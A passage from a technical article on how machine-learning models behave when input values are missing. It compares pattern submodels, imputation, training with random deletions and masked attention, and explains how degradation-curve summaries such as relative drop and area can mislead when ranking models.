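| 50% | 1,324 | 293 | 1,617 |
| 70% | 1,519 | 602 | 2,120 |
| 90% | 1,706 | 680 | 2,386 |

The total loss hardly changes between 10% and 50% missing data because the network fails to use the extra data available at 10%, where its excess is more than twice as large as at the rate it trained on. A degradation curve would therefore make the network look more robust to missing data than it is. From 50% to 90%, the total rises by 768, of which 382 is information loss and 387 is additional excess (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

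### Pattern submodels

The most direct way to approximate the best predictor for each mask is to train a separate model on only the records with that mask. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, call these models pattern submodels. A new patient's prediction comes from the submodel that matches their mask. The method needs no imputation and no assumption about why values are missing.

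Minimizing the expected loss within each mask minimizes the overall expected loss, because the overall loss is the sum over masks of P(M = m) times the expected loss within that mask. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume point out that this argument doesn't apply to AUROC, because AUROC also compares patients who have different masks. Two submodels can each rank their own patients perfectly, and the merged ranking can still be poor.

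Complete-case submodels are an alternative that uses more of the data. If only age can be missing, the pattern submodel for patients without a recorded age is trained on those patients alone, while the complete-case submodel is trained on everyone and ignores age. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, a review of methods for clinical prediction, describes both approaches and notes that pattern submodels don't require knowing why values are missing. Complete-case submodels do depend on the reason, but they can handle masks that never occurred in training, and random deletion in a stress test creates many of these.

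Pattern submodels have trouble with rare masks even when those masks occur in training. In the Bordeaux accident data, Catoire and colleagues measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Pattern submodels scored 0.129 on the 424 patients with complete records but 0.343 on the 15 who lacked entries for both blood oxygen and coagulation, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everybody. The study's comparison with multiple imputation is less informative, because imputation scored 0.228 overall, worse than the roughly 0.170 from giving every patient the average risk of 21.7%.

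Stempfle, Panahi and Johansson (2022), in *Sharing Pattern Submodels for Prediction with Missing Values*, propose a compromise for linear models. All masks share a main set of coefficients, each mask adds its own corrections, and a penalty during training pushes unnecessary corrections to zero. For Gaussian inputs they derive the ideal corrections:

Δ_obs = Σ_obs⁻¹ Σ_obs,mis θ_mis,

where θ_mis holds the main coefficients of the missing inputs. In the two-input example, the main coefficient of x₁ is 1 and the correction is 0.8, which adds up to the familiar 1.8. Filling gaps with zero and using one set of coefficients for every mask amounts to setting all corrections to zero. In the example that is right only if the inputs are uncorrelated.

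### Should the best predictor use the mask?

The definition of f* lets it use the mask as evidence, but that is a choice. Catoire and colleagues distinguish two targets that a model may aim for:

- the missingness-unconditional target, P(Y | X_obs), which uses only the observed values;
- the missingness-conditional target, P(Y | X_obs, M), which also uses the mask.

Their example is a model that predicts traumatic brain injury from whether a patient takes anticoagulants. Patients with a brain injury are less able to report their medication. If the answer is missing, the unconditional target is the rate of brain injury among all patients, while the conditional target is the higher rate among patients whose medication is unknown.

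The targets are the same when the mask adds no information about the outcome to what the observed values provide. This is always true for MCAR gaps but may not be for MAR gaps, because Rubin's definition counts the outcome as observed data during training and so allows the gaps to depend on it.

When the targets differ, the conditional target has the lower achievable error, as long as missingness stays related to the data in the same way. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* gives an extreme example where the outcome equals a single input that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If half of the values are missing at random, the best guess for a missing value is 1/2, and the average squared error is 1/8. If the input is missing exactly when it is 1, half of the values are still missing, but each missing value must be 1, so the error is 0.

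Injected gaps change what a missing value means, as the Bordeaux data show. Of the 121 patients without an entry for low blood oxygen, 48 (40%) had a severe injury, compared with 22% of all 678 patients. If a tester randomly deleted half of the 557 remaining entries, that would add about 278 gaps, about 50 of them for patients with severe injuries. The share of severe injuries among patients with a gap would fall to about 24%. A frozen model that had learned to predict a 40% risk from a gap alone would then greatly overestimate the risk for these patients.

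The identity counts this error as excess because f₁* is the best predictor for the gaps in the test, including the injected ones. The model had no access to the tester's deletion rate, so some excess is not a fault in how the model was built. A model trained toward the unconditional target would predict 22% for these gaps both before and after the deletion. Catoire and colleagues therefore describe the choice of target as a trade-off between the information in the mask and the risk that the mask's meaning will change.

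### When the gaps change between training and use

Rockenschaub and colleagues' result, that the best predictor survives a shift between MCAR or MAR gaps, has a simple proof in a special case that Zhou and colleagues worked out earlier. The model can see which values are missing, and the gaps either are independent of the data or depend only on inputs that are always present. Missingness shift is then a case of covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome given those inputs does not:

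P_train(Y | observed values, mask) = P_use(Y | observed values, mask).

The short proof uses Bayes' rule to write the probability on either side as a fraction. The numerator is the chance of the mask, given the inputs that are always present, times a sum over all values that the missing inputs could have. The chance of the mask is the only factor that differs between training and use, and it cancels because the denominator contains it too. *Tensorial Mixture Models* (2016) had already shown that, for MAR gaps, the optimal classifier doesn't depend on how the gaps arose.

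The cancellation fails when values are missing not at random (MNAR). *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) covers this wider case, in which a change in what doctors measure alters both the mix of observed inputs and their relationship to the outcome.

The theorem is about the best predictor, not a trained model. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* proves that a model can match the best predictor on every training record and still differ from it on the test data. This can happen, for example, when two inputs are never missing together in training. The model's predictions for records that lack both then have no effect on its training error, so they could be anything.

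Zhou and colleagues focus mostly on hidden gaps, where a missing value appears as a zero and no indicator marks it. In one of their examples, two inputs are copies of the same quantity, and the outcome is that quantity plus noise. During training the first copy is almost always missing and the second almost never is, so a linear model puts nearly all its weight on the second. In use, the rates are reversed. The second column is then almost all zeros, so the model's error approaches that of always predicting the mean, even though the first column holds a nearly complete copy of the same information.

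A further construction makes the error worse than that. Let

x₁ = ν₁, x₂ = a·x₁ + ν₂, y = b·x₁ + c·x₂ + ν₃,

where the three ν terms are independent standard normal variables. The training data are complete, so the best linear model learns the coefficients b and c and has an error of 1, the variance of ν₃. In use, x₁ is always missing and appears as 0. The model predicts c·x₂ and misses by b·x₁ + ν₃, which gives a squared error of b² + 1. The variance of y, which is also the error of always predicting its mean, is (b + ac)² + c² + 1. Choosing a = −b/c makes the first term vanish, and the ratio of the two errors becomes

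(b² + 1) / (c² + 1).

A large b and a small c can make this ratio arbitrarily large. With b = 3, c = 1 and a = −3, the model has an error of 10 without x₁, while always predicting the mean has an error of 2. The input x₁ raises y by 3 units directly and lowers it by 3 units through x₂. These effects cancel in the full model, but without x₁ only the effect through x₂ remains, which misleads the prediction. The best predictor after the removal is 0.1x₂, with an error of 1.9. Information loss therefore accounts for 0.9 of the total rise of 9, and excess accounts for the other 8.1.

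An indicator would not have helped this model, because it would have had the same value in every training record and the model could have learned nothing from it. In the example with two copies, an indicator would help, because both kinds of gap occur in training and a flexible model could learn to use whichever copy is present.

### Estimating the best achievable error by retraining

With real data nobody knows f*, so testers estimate its error by training a new model. They apply the test's deletion rule to the training records, using fresh random draws, and train the new model on these masked records. They then score it and the frozen model on the same masked test records. The new model's error is an estimate of L₁*, and the gap between the two errors is an estimate of the excess.

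For feature removal, this means deleting the column and training again without it. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, give the statistical theory. They define the importance of a group of inputs s as

ψ_s = V(f₀) − V(f₀,ₛ),

where V is a measure of predictive performance, f₀ is the best predictor with all inputs and f₀,ₛ is the best one that ignores s. This is the information loss under feature removal, and it is never negative. V can be R², accuracy, AUROC or deviance, a measure based on the log-likelihood. In the two-input example with correlation 0.8, removing x₂ lowers the best achievable R² from 1 to 0.90, while the R² of the frozen model with mean filling drops to 0.72. A tester who read importance off the frozen model would make x₂ look almost three times as important as it is.

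To estimate ψ_s, Williamson and colleagues fit flexible models with and without the inputs and subtract the scores. They show that this difference needs no correction for bias in large samples, because f₀ maximizes V and small errors in estimating f₀ therefore barely change the score. Their confidence intervals require, among other conditions, that the fitted models approach the best ones faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. A few hundred patients may be far too few for this large-sample result to apply to a network. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same definition of importance.

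Retrained references also work for scattered gaps. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* uses them for house prices in King County, in the US. Its method, StableMiss, was trained with 50% of values missing and had an RMSE of about $329,000 at that rate and $831,000 at 90%. A version trained at 90% had an RMSE of $482,000 at the same 90% rate. By this estimate, information loss explains $153,000 of the $502,000 rise, and the remaining $349,000 is excess.

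This calculation assumes that StableMiss has no excess at 50%, because the frozen model and the reference are the same model at that rate. The simulation described above suggests otherwise, since StableMiss trained at 50% had an RMSE 283 above the best possible value of 1,324. Comparing a model with a retrained reference can't reveal a weakness that both share. The paper's traffic-speed experiment has a different problem, since its reference figure is the error on the training data, which tends to be too low.

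A retrained reference therefore estimates the best achievable error, and other models may beat it. Its true error can't be below L₁*, but it may be well above it, because training on records with many gaps is harder and the reference's architecture may be a poor fit for the task. When the reference falls short, the estimated excess of the frozen model is too small and can even be negative. Broader training beat the retrained reference in a study of wearable sensors, which a later section covers. The section on tabular data returns to the retraining comparison in TabFSBench.

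Zhou and colleagues call their retrained models "oracles", but other models sometimes had lower error. In a test with thyroid data and synthetic outcomes, the XGBoost oracle had an error of 0.316, as a share of the outcome's variance, compared with 0.310 for an unadjusted XGBoost model trained on data with fewer gaps. That difference is small enough to be chance. The difference was clearer when they tried to predict deaths in intensive care at two hospitals. The linear oracle, trained and tested at the second hospital, had a squared error of 0.121, while a model that had lost all its inputs to a failed imputation, and so predicted the same risk for every patient, had 0.090. The oracle did rank patients better, with an AUROC of 0.601 against 0.5, so whether it is a good reference depends on the measure.

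A tester can get a closer estimate of L₁* by training several kinds of reference model and keeping the one with the lowest error, ideally chosen on separate validation data. In Zhou and colleagues' test with census data and synthetic outcomes, the retrained linear model had an error of 0.420, XGBoost 0.398 and a neural network 0.389. A tester who had retrained only the linear model would have overestimated the achievable error by at least about 8%, since the best possible error may be lower than the neural network's.

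## Why do networks lose more than they must, and what reduces the excess?

A trained network can have excess loss on incomplete records for several reasons, and the right remedy depends on the cause. A placeholder may produce an input unlike anything in the training data. A missingness indicator may have had the same value throughout training, or its meaning may have changed since. An imputation method may depend on values that are also missing.

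### Placeholders that create unfamiliar records

A typical placeholder value can still produce an unusual record. In the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.8, suppose x₁ is 2 and the tester replaces x₂ with its mean, 0. Among training records with x₁ = 2, x₂ averages 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the placeholder is about 2.7 standard deviations below that average. Such records were rare in training and had little effect on the training error, so the network's response to them could be almost anything.

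The effect is easiest to see in images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named it missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, and removed 16 × 16 pixel patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They compared two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a full rectangle of pixels, so they blacked out the removed patches. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which turns each patch into a token (a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position) and processes the tokens as a set, so they left out the tokens of the removed patches.

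With half of the patches gone, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph with black squares in it slightly resembles. The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, they were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The vision transformer usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class.

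Replacing patches with the dataset's average color or random colors gave results similar to blacking them out. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but left in some of the information the test was meant to remove. The architecture also matters. The vision transformer was much less biased than the ResNet even with blacked-out patches, and leaving out the patches' tokens reduced its bias further.

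Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random. The retrained ResNet kept its predictions until many more patches were removed, while retraining hardly changed the vision transformer's behavior. This suggests that much of the original ResNet's instability was avoidable. However, they counted how often predictions changed, which doesn't directly estimate excess loss because changing a prediction can be the right response to losing information.

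### Indicators that were constant or have changed their meaning

A missing indicator is useless to a network that never saw a gap in training. If the indicator is always 0, the gradient of any weight w that multiplies it is also 0:

∂L/∂w = δ × 0 = 0,

where L is the training loss and δ is the gradient at the unit that receives the input. The weight stays at its random starting value, unless the training method shrinks all weights toward zero. When a value goes missing at test time, the indicator becomes 1 and adds this random number to the unit. If k values go missing, the unit receives the sum of k random numbers, whose typical size grows with √k. A learned code for "missing" has the same problem, because training never adjusts a code that it never uses.

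If the training data do have gaps, the network can learn from the indicator, but random deletion at test time then changes what the indicator means. When a share p of an input is naturally missing and the tester deletes a share q of the rest, the natural gaps make up

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

of all its gaps. In the surgical data, deleting 20% of the remaining values leaves the liver tests with 91% natural gaps. For heart rate, which was missing for only 1% of patients, the figure is 5%. The indicator for heart rate therefore loses nearly all of its original meaning, while those for the liver tests keep most of theirs.

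### Imputation methods that need the missing values

Suppose two inputs, a and b, are both close copies of x₂, and an imputation method has learned to estimate x₂ as 0.5a + 0.5b. If b is also missing and the software first fills it with its mean of 0, the estimate becomes 0.5a. This is about half the correct value, even though a alone is enough to recover x₂ almost exactly.

Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, give a severe real example. They trained models on 470 patients to predict survival in a type of lung cancer from 197 gene mutations, then tested them on 102 patients from a US cohort with data on only 22 of the 197. They filled the 175 missing inputs either with training means or by copying from the five most similar training patients (nearest-neighbor imputation). They scored the models with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the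 right order, where chance is 0.5.

All five models that needed imputation did worse with nearest-neighbor imputation than with mean imputation. A random survival forest scored 0.437 with nearest neighbors and 0.553 with means. A Cox model, the standard linear model of survival, scored 0.496 and 0.570. Twenty-two mutations are probably too few to find patients who are similar in the other 175. For the Cox model, filling a column with its mean adds the same constant to every patient's risk score, so the ranking depends only on the observed inputs. Nearest-neighbor imputation adds a different error for each patient, which distorts the ranking.

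### Correcting the outputs of a frozen network

Retraining isn't possible for someone who has access only to a model's outputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction called MCal that leaves the network as it is. A classifier computes a raw score for each class before it converts the scores to probabilities. MCal replaces the list of scores z with

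Wz + b,

where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. With m classes this takes m² + m numbers, or 20 for a dataset of brain scans with four classes. To find them, MCal deletes inputs from a set of records and adjusts W and b until the corrected predictions match the network's own predictions on the complete records as closely as possible. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no poor local optimum in which the search could get stuck, and each fit took at most five seconds. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each deletion rate.

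They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after deletion:

bias = Σ p′_c ln(p′_c / p_c),

where p_c is the share of complete records for which it predicts class c, and p′_c is the share after deletion. The bias is 0 if the shares are the same. An earlier, anonymous draft of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* has these averages over the deletion rates:

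| Data | Model | Unchanged | Retrained | Built-in handling of gaps | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Vision transformer | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | Vision transformer | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | Vision transformer | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA exam questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA exam questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
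| PhysioNet patient records | XGBoost | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer measurements | XGBoost | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | XGBoost | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, but the comparison with retraining favors MCal. Sridhar and colleagues retrained only one model per dataset, with half of the inputs deleted, but used a separate MCal correction for each rate of missing data. A single MCal correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining.

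The measure itself also has a weakness, because it treats any change in how often each class is predicted as bias. Suppose 70% of patients are healthy and a perfect classifier loses all its inputs. The most accurate remaining strategy is to predict "healthy" for everybody, which has a bias of ln(1/0.7) = 0.36, higher than any figure in the table. A classifier that assigned the right number of patients to each class at random would be less accurate but have a bias of about 0.

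Checking accuracy is therefore necessary. Sridhar and colleagues report it for the brain scans, MedQA and PhysioNet, where the corrected models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate at every deletion rate. This includes complete inputs, for which a user could switch the correction off anyway.

Correcting the outputs can remove only some kinds of excess. In the two-input example, the model predicts x₁ when x₂ is missing, and the best prediction is 1.8x₁, so multiplying the output by 1.8 removes all the excess. In a second example, y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where x₃ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ and x₂ is independent of both. Without x₃, a model with mean filling predicts x₁ + x₂, while the best prediction is 1.8x₁ + x₂. Rescaling the sum can't produce this, because the sum doesn't determine how much came from x₁. The best factor is 1.4, which reduces the excess from 0.64 to 0.32,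 and removing the rest requires a change inside the model.

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) presents a related method, ReCalX, which adjusts a model's confidence on altered inputs instead of how often it picks each class.

### Training with random deletions

Another remedy is to delete values during training, with a fresh random selection each time the network processes a record. In the two-input example, take a linear model that fills gaps with 0 and gives both inputs the same coefficient w. If training deletes each input with probability q, the best coefficient is

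w = 1.8 / (1 + 0.8(1 − q)).

Without deletions, w is 1, which is right for complete records. With q = 50%, w is about 1.29. The error on records that lack one input falls from 1.0 to 0.62 (the minimum is 0.36), but the error on complete records rises from 0 to 0.29. Given which values are missing, a model can avoid this trade-off by using a coefficient of 1 for complete records and 1.8 for the others. Adding an indicator isn't enough for a linear model to do this, because the indicator can only add a constant to the prediction. A neural network can combine the indicator with the values and learn both rules.

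Random deletion has another drawback when natural gaps are informative. In the Bordeaux accident data, extra random gaps would weaken the link between a missing entry and a severe injury. A network that learned this weaker link would handle random deletions better but would underestimate the risk for patients whose entries were already missing.

Two older experiments show the benefit and its limits. In *Variational Auto-Decoder*, Zadeh, Liang and colleagues (2019) varied the missing rate independently in training and testing, using models that reconstructed incomplete pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. One model was a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the incomplete picture into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. Another was GAIN, which trains a network to fill gaps so well that a second network can't tell the filled pixels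 from the original ones. Both did well only when the training and test rates were similar.

The auto-decoder named in the paper's title did well across the grid. It has no encoder. For each picture, it searches for the code whose decoded version best matches the pixels that are present, so it needs no placeholder for the missing ones, but it has to run a new search every time. The experiment measured reconstruction, so it doesn't show how well a classifier would have done.

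Ostertag, Beurton-Aimar and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Brain Degeneration with a Multimodal Siamese Neural Network*, tested random deletion in a clinical network. It predicts cognitive decline from brain scans and clinical measurements taken at two visits. Each time the network went through the training data, every patient had a 10% chance of losing two random clinical values from each visit, which became zeros. The AUROC on the test patients was:

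| Clinical values missing at test | Trained without deletions | Trained with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.978 | 0.972 |
| 12.5% | 0.951 | 0.964 |
| 25% | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| 37.5% | 0.873 | 0.887 |

Training with deletions lowered AUROC by 0.006 on complete data, and its largest gain was 0.042. But the test set had only 57 patients, so a single AUROC near 0.92 has a standard error of roughly 0.04. Ostertag and colleagues report that missing values significantly lowered the AUROC of the network trained without deletions (p = 0.034) but not of the network trained with them (p = 0.064). That doesn't establish a difference between the two networks, because neither test compared them directly.

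Lee and colleagues (2025) offer a much larger grid. They averaged AUROC over ten tabular datasets, with 0%, 15% or 30% of the values missing in training and in testing. The results for MAR gaps, on a scale of 0 to 100, include:

| Model | Missing in training | 0% missing at test | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, zero filling | 0% | 77.4 | 74.2 | 69.4 |
| | 15% | 80.1 | 78.6 | 77.1 |
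| | 30% | 79.8 | 78.7 | 78.0 |
| XGBoost | 0% | 91.2 | 82.3 | 75.3 |
| | 15% | 90.3 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| | 30% | 89.7 | 88.1 | 86.2 |
| SAINT | 0% | 90.0 | 85.4 | 82.4 |
| | 15% | 89.2 | 88.0 | 85.9 |
| | 30% | 88.7 | 87.6 | 85.9 |
| MIRRAMS | 0% | 91.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 |
| | 15% | 90.1 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| | 30% | 89.8 | 88.5 | 87.1 |

XGBoost also benefits from training on incomplete data. With 15% of its training data missing, it gains 11 points at a 30% test rate and loses less than one point on complete data. However, the best training rate mostly no longer matches the test rate. At the 30% test rate, XGBoost does slightly better after training with 15% missing than with 30%. One reason is that values missing from the training data in this grid stay missing throughout training, so a higher rate leaves less to learn from. Fresh random deletions hide a value on some passes and show it on others.

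MIRRAMS, Lee and colleagues' own method, does use fresh deletions. It hides a further 20% of the values and trains the network to predict the outcome from both the fuller and the thinned version of each record. When the network is at least 95% confident in its prediction from the fuller version, MIRRAMS also trains it to make the same prediction from the thinned one. This extra training did not hurt performance on complete data, where MIRRAMS scored 91.9, compared with 90.8 without training to predict outcomes from thinned records and 91.4 without training to match predictions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the deletions keep the network from overfitting.

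SAINT, which has both missing indicators and a learned code for "missing", gains 3.5 points at the 30% test rate when the training data have gaps. This fits the explanation that indicators are of little use until they vary in training, but doesn't prove it. Lee and colleagues didn't test SAINT without indicators, and the zero-filled network, which has none, gains even more.

Yavuz and colleagues (2026) varied how much training deletes. For each patient their method draws the number of deleted inputs at random, from zero up to a chosen maximum. The C-index for lung cancer was:

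| Maximum share deleted in training | Validation patients, complete | Other hospitals, complete | US cohort, 175 of 197 inputs missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.597 | 0.555 |
| 25% | 0.518 | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| 50% | 0.517 | 0.602 | 0.570 |
| 75% | 0.491 | 0.512 | 0.542 |
| 100% | 0.508 | 0.544 | 0.536 |

On complete data, moderate deletion during training looks harmless and heavy deletion looks harmful. With a maximum of 50%, training never deletes more than 98 inputs, yet the resulting network did best in the US cohort, where 175 were missing. The network trained with a maximum of 100%, the only setting that allows 175 deletions, did worst there. These differences are small for cohorts of about a hundred patients. Yavuz and colleagues also chose 50% as their default because it gave the most consistent results across cohorts. Those included the test cohorts, so the results for 50%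 look better than they should. Choosing by performance on the validation patients would have led to 25%, which did worse than no deletion at the other hospitals.

They found a clearer benefit in glioblastoma, a brain cancer, where no cohort had missing inputs. With the 50% maximum, the C-index rose from 0.548 to 0.583 in one outside cohort and from 0.501 to 0.567 in another, but fell from 0.549 to 0.533 on the validation patients.

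### Architectures that use the mask

A network can also use the mask to keep placeholders out of its calculations. In a transformer, attention combines tokens in a weighted average. With masked attention, the weight of input j is

exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k), summed over the inputs k that are present,

where s_j is a score that the network computes for input j. A missing input gets a weight of exactly 0, so its placeholder has no effect. SHIFT, the network of Yavuz and colleagues, works this way, and leaving out a vision transformer's tokens has the same result.

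The remaining weights then grow so that they still add up to 1, which amounts to an assumption about the missing input. Consider a stripped-down attention layer that gives x₁ and x₂ equal weights and doubles their average to get y = x₁ + x₂. Without x₂, it predicts 2x₁, as if the missing input were equal to the one that is present. How well this works depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | Best prediction | Excess with mean filling | Excess with masked attention |
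|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8x₁ | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0 | x₁ | 0 | 1.0 |
| −0.8 | 0.2x₁ | 0.64 | 3.24 |

Real transformers have many layers and can learn to count their inputs, but only if the number of inputs varies in training. The example may help explain why Jain and colleagues' vision transformer needed no retraining, because the patches of a photograph often resemble each other.

Their result did not hold for the medical images of Sridhar and colleagues. With masked attention, the bias of those vision transformers was between 0.14 and 0.154, little better than with blacked-out patches on two datasets and worse on the third. In the US lung cancer cohort, SHIFT, which masks out placeholders, scored 0.555 without training deletions. With them it scored 0.570, the same as a simple Cox model with mean filling.

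XGBoost has a similar weakness. At each split in its decision trees, it sends missing values down a default branch, which it chooses using the gaps in the training data. If the training data had no gaps, the default has no basis in the data. This probably explains why XGBoost's built-in handling produced twice as much bias as mean filling on the breast cancer measurements and nearly three times as much on the fetal heart data. It also fits the sharp fall in Lee and colleagues' grid after training on complete data.

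Other designs, such as Abdelhack and colleagues' modulated layer, use the mask to set the network's weights. Others, such as the wearable-sensor model LSM-2, mask both natural and added gaps during training.

### The advantage of sharing the tester's mask generator

Many papers that propose training with random deletions also test with random deletions, often using the same code. The proposed model has then been trained on the same distribution of masks used in the test, while the models it is compared with may not have been.

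The effect can be large even when both models have trained with deletions. Suppose a model has 15 inputs and the test deletes each with probability 80%. About 65% of the test records then lack at least 12 inputs. Such records are just as common in training at the 80% rate, but make up only 1.8% of the training records at a 50% rate. Errors on these rare records add little to the second model's training loss, so training only weakly corrects them.

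Lee and colleagues' grid shows how much this can matter. With complete training data and 30% of the values missing at test, MIRRAMS leads XGBoost by 12.3 points. MIRRAMS deletes values at random during training, so only XGBoost has had no training on missing values. When 15% of the training data is missing for both, the lead shrinks to 1.2 points. Most of the original lead therefore came from training with missing values, which XGBoost can do too.

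Feitelberg and colleagues use the advantage deliberately, by training versions of their imputation network that differ only in the mask generator. On the patterns they were trained for, the specialized versions beat 14 established imputation methods. The mask generator may not account for the whole improvement, since the other methods also work differently. The comparison measures errors in the filled-in values, so the effect on a later prediction could be larger or smaller.

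Training one network on many patterns, which would seem to remove the advantage, proved difficult. When Feitelberg and colleagues trained on MCAR, MAR and Self-MNAR gaps together, the network concentrated on Self-MNAR and did worse overall. When they trained on one pattern after another, the network forgot the earlier ones.

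## How should a degradation curve be read?

A degradation curve has one score for every deletion rate. Testers usually condense the curve to a single number to rank models, and the way they condense it can reverse the ranking.

Let S₀ be the score before any deletion, S_q the score at deletion rate q, and c the score from random guessing, which is 0.5 for AUROC. Suppose the AUROC of two hypothetical models falls linearly as the share of values deleted rises from 0% to 60%. Model A falls from 0.90 to 0.72, and model B from 0.76 to 0.70.

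| Summary | Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | S₀ − S_q | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Relative drop | (S₀ − S_q) / S₀ | 20% | 8% |
| Share of above-chance performance retained | (S_q − c) / (S₀ − c) | 55% | 77% |
| Area under the curve, divided by the range of rates | average of S_q over the rates | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Crossing rate | rate at which S_q falls below a required level, here 0.75 | 50% | 10% |

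A has the higher AUROC at every deletion rate, so a hospital choosing between the two models should pick A, even though B looks better on the first three measures. B retains more of its performance partly because its performance was lower to begin with. If it never learned to use the glucose reading, for example, deleting that reading can't lower its AUROC. The drops are still useful to a hospital that already runs A and wants to know how much performance it would lose by ordering fewer tests.

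Relative drops also depend on how the score is expressed. If accuracy falls from 98% to 96%, the relative drop is 2%, but the error rate doubles. If AUROC falls from 0.90 to chance (0.50), the relative drop is only 44%. Reporting the share of above-chance performance that the model retains corrects for this, but that share is unstable when the model starts close to chance. For example, if sampling noise moves AUROC from 0.52 to 0.53, the retained share is 150%.

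The crossing rate is the most practical summary if there is a real minimum standard, but it is imprecise for flat curves. B loses 0.001 of AUROC per percentage point deleted, so an error of 0.01 in its measured score moves the crossing rate by 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 for A. *RESMETRIC* (2025) applies a similar idea to performance over time, reporting both the total time a classifier spends below 80% accuracy and the area under its curve.

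*MultiBench* (2021), a benchmark for models that combine several types of input, uses two area measures. Relative robustness is the area between a model's curve and a baseline's. Effective robustness is the same area after shifting the baseline's curve to start at the model's starting score. With B as the baseline and the range of rates scaled to 1, A's relative robustness is 0.81 − 0.73 = +0.08. Shifting B's curve up by 0.14 raises its average to 0.87, so A's effective robustness is 0.81 − 0.87 = −0.06. Because the shift cancels the difference in starting scores, effective robustness compares average absolute drops and favors B for the same reason the absolute drop does.

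The conflict also occurs with real models. In *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024), models with higher accuracy tended to have higher relative robustness but lower effective robustness, and very few had positive values of both.

*MissMAC-Bench* (2026), which tests emotion recognition with missing modalities, reports the mean ("competence") and standard deviation ("resilience") of scores across missing-data conditions. A low standard deviation counts as resilient, so a model that always guesses would be rated perfectly resilient. The standard deviation should therefore be read only alongside the mean.

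### Averages can hide a crossing

A and B never cross, so the area ranks them correctly. When two curves cross, the area depends on which rates the tester includes.

Ferrini and colleagues provide a real case. Their Synthetic dataset is an artificial network of 1,000 points with five inputs each. GNNmim is their own graph network, the one with zero-filling and missing indicators. GOODIE, from Yun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Oldie but Goodie*, combines two sources of information: it spreads the known inputs along the links of the graph to fill gaps, and it spreads the known labels the same way. Under uniform deletion, the F1 scores were:

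| Values missing | GNNmim | GOODIE |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.983 | 0.812 |
| 20% | 0.861 | 0.792 |
| 40% | 0.791 | 0.758 |
| 50% | 0.739 | 0.747 |
| 60% | 0.714 | 0.773 |
| 80% | 0.649 | 0.771 |
| 99% | 0.535 | 0.762 |
| Average, 0–99% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Average, 0–40% | 0.87 | 0.79 |

GOODIE beats GNNmim by 0.02 on average over the full range of missing rates, but loses by 0.08 over rates up to 40%. An unweighted average gives 10% and 90% missing data equal weight, though few applications are equally likely to encounter both. *MultiBench* describes a model with higher relative robustness as more accurate at all levels of imperfection, but a positive area between the curves doesn't guarantee that. GOODIE has a positive area relative to GNNmim, yet it is worse at every tested rate up to 40%.

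GOODIE's score also rises from 0.742 at 70% missing to 0.776 at 90% missing. An average hides both this rise and the crossing. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026), a kit for testing methods that infer causes from time series, also summarizes robustness as an average error over data conditions and severity levels, so its summary scores have the same limitation.

These are matched-gap results, like all of Ferrini and colleagues' curves below, so they are more informative about the data than about how a frozen network would perform with the extra gaps.

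### A flat curve from a model that ignores its inputs

GOODIE's curve is even flatter on Electric, a dataset built from a model of the Texas power grid. The task is to classify each of 2,000 connection points by voltage level. GOODIE's F1 stays between 0.582 and 0.592 from 0% to 80% missing and is 0.592 at 99%, so the five electrical and geographical inputs evidently contribute almost nothing to its predictions.

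FairAC, a method that estimates missing inputs from neighboring points, falls from 0.963 to 0.852 at 80% missing. Several methods on this dataset fall to 0.260 when they have almost no inputs left, so 0.260 is a reasonable value for c. With that value, GOODIE retains 101% of its above-chance performance and FairAC retains 84%. FairAC still scores 0.26 higher than GOODIE at 80% missing, although it has degraded more by this measure.

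### What the information bound allows

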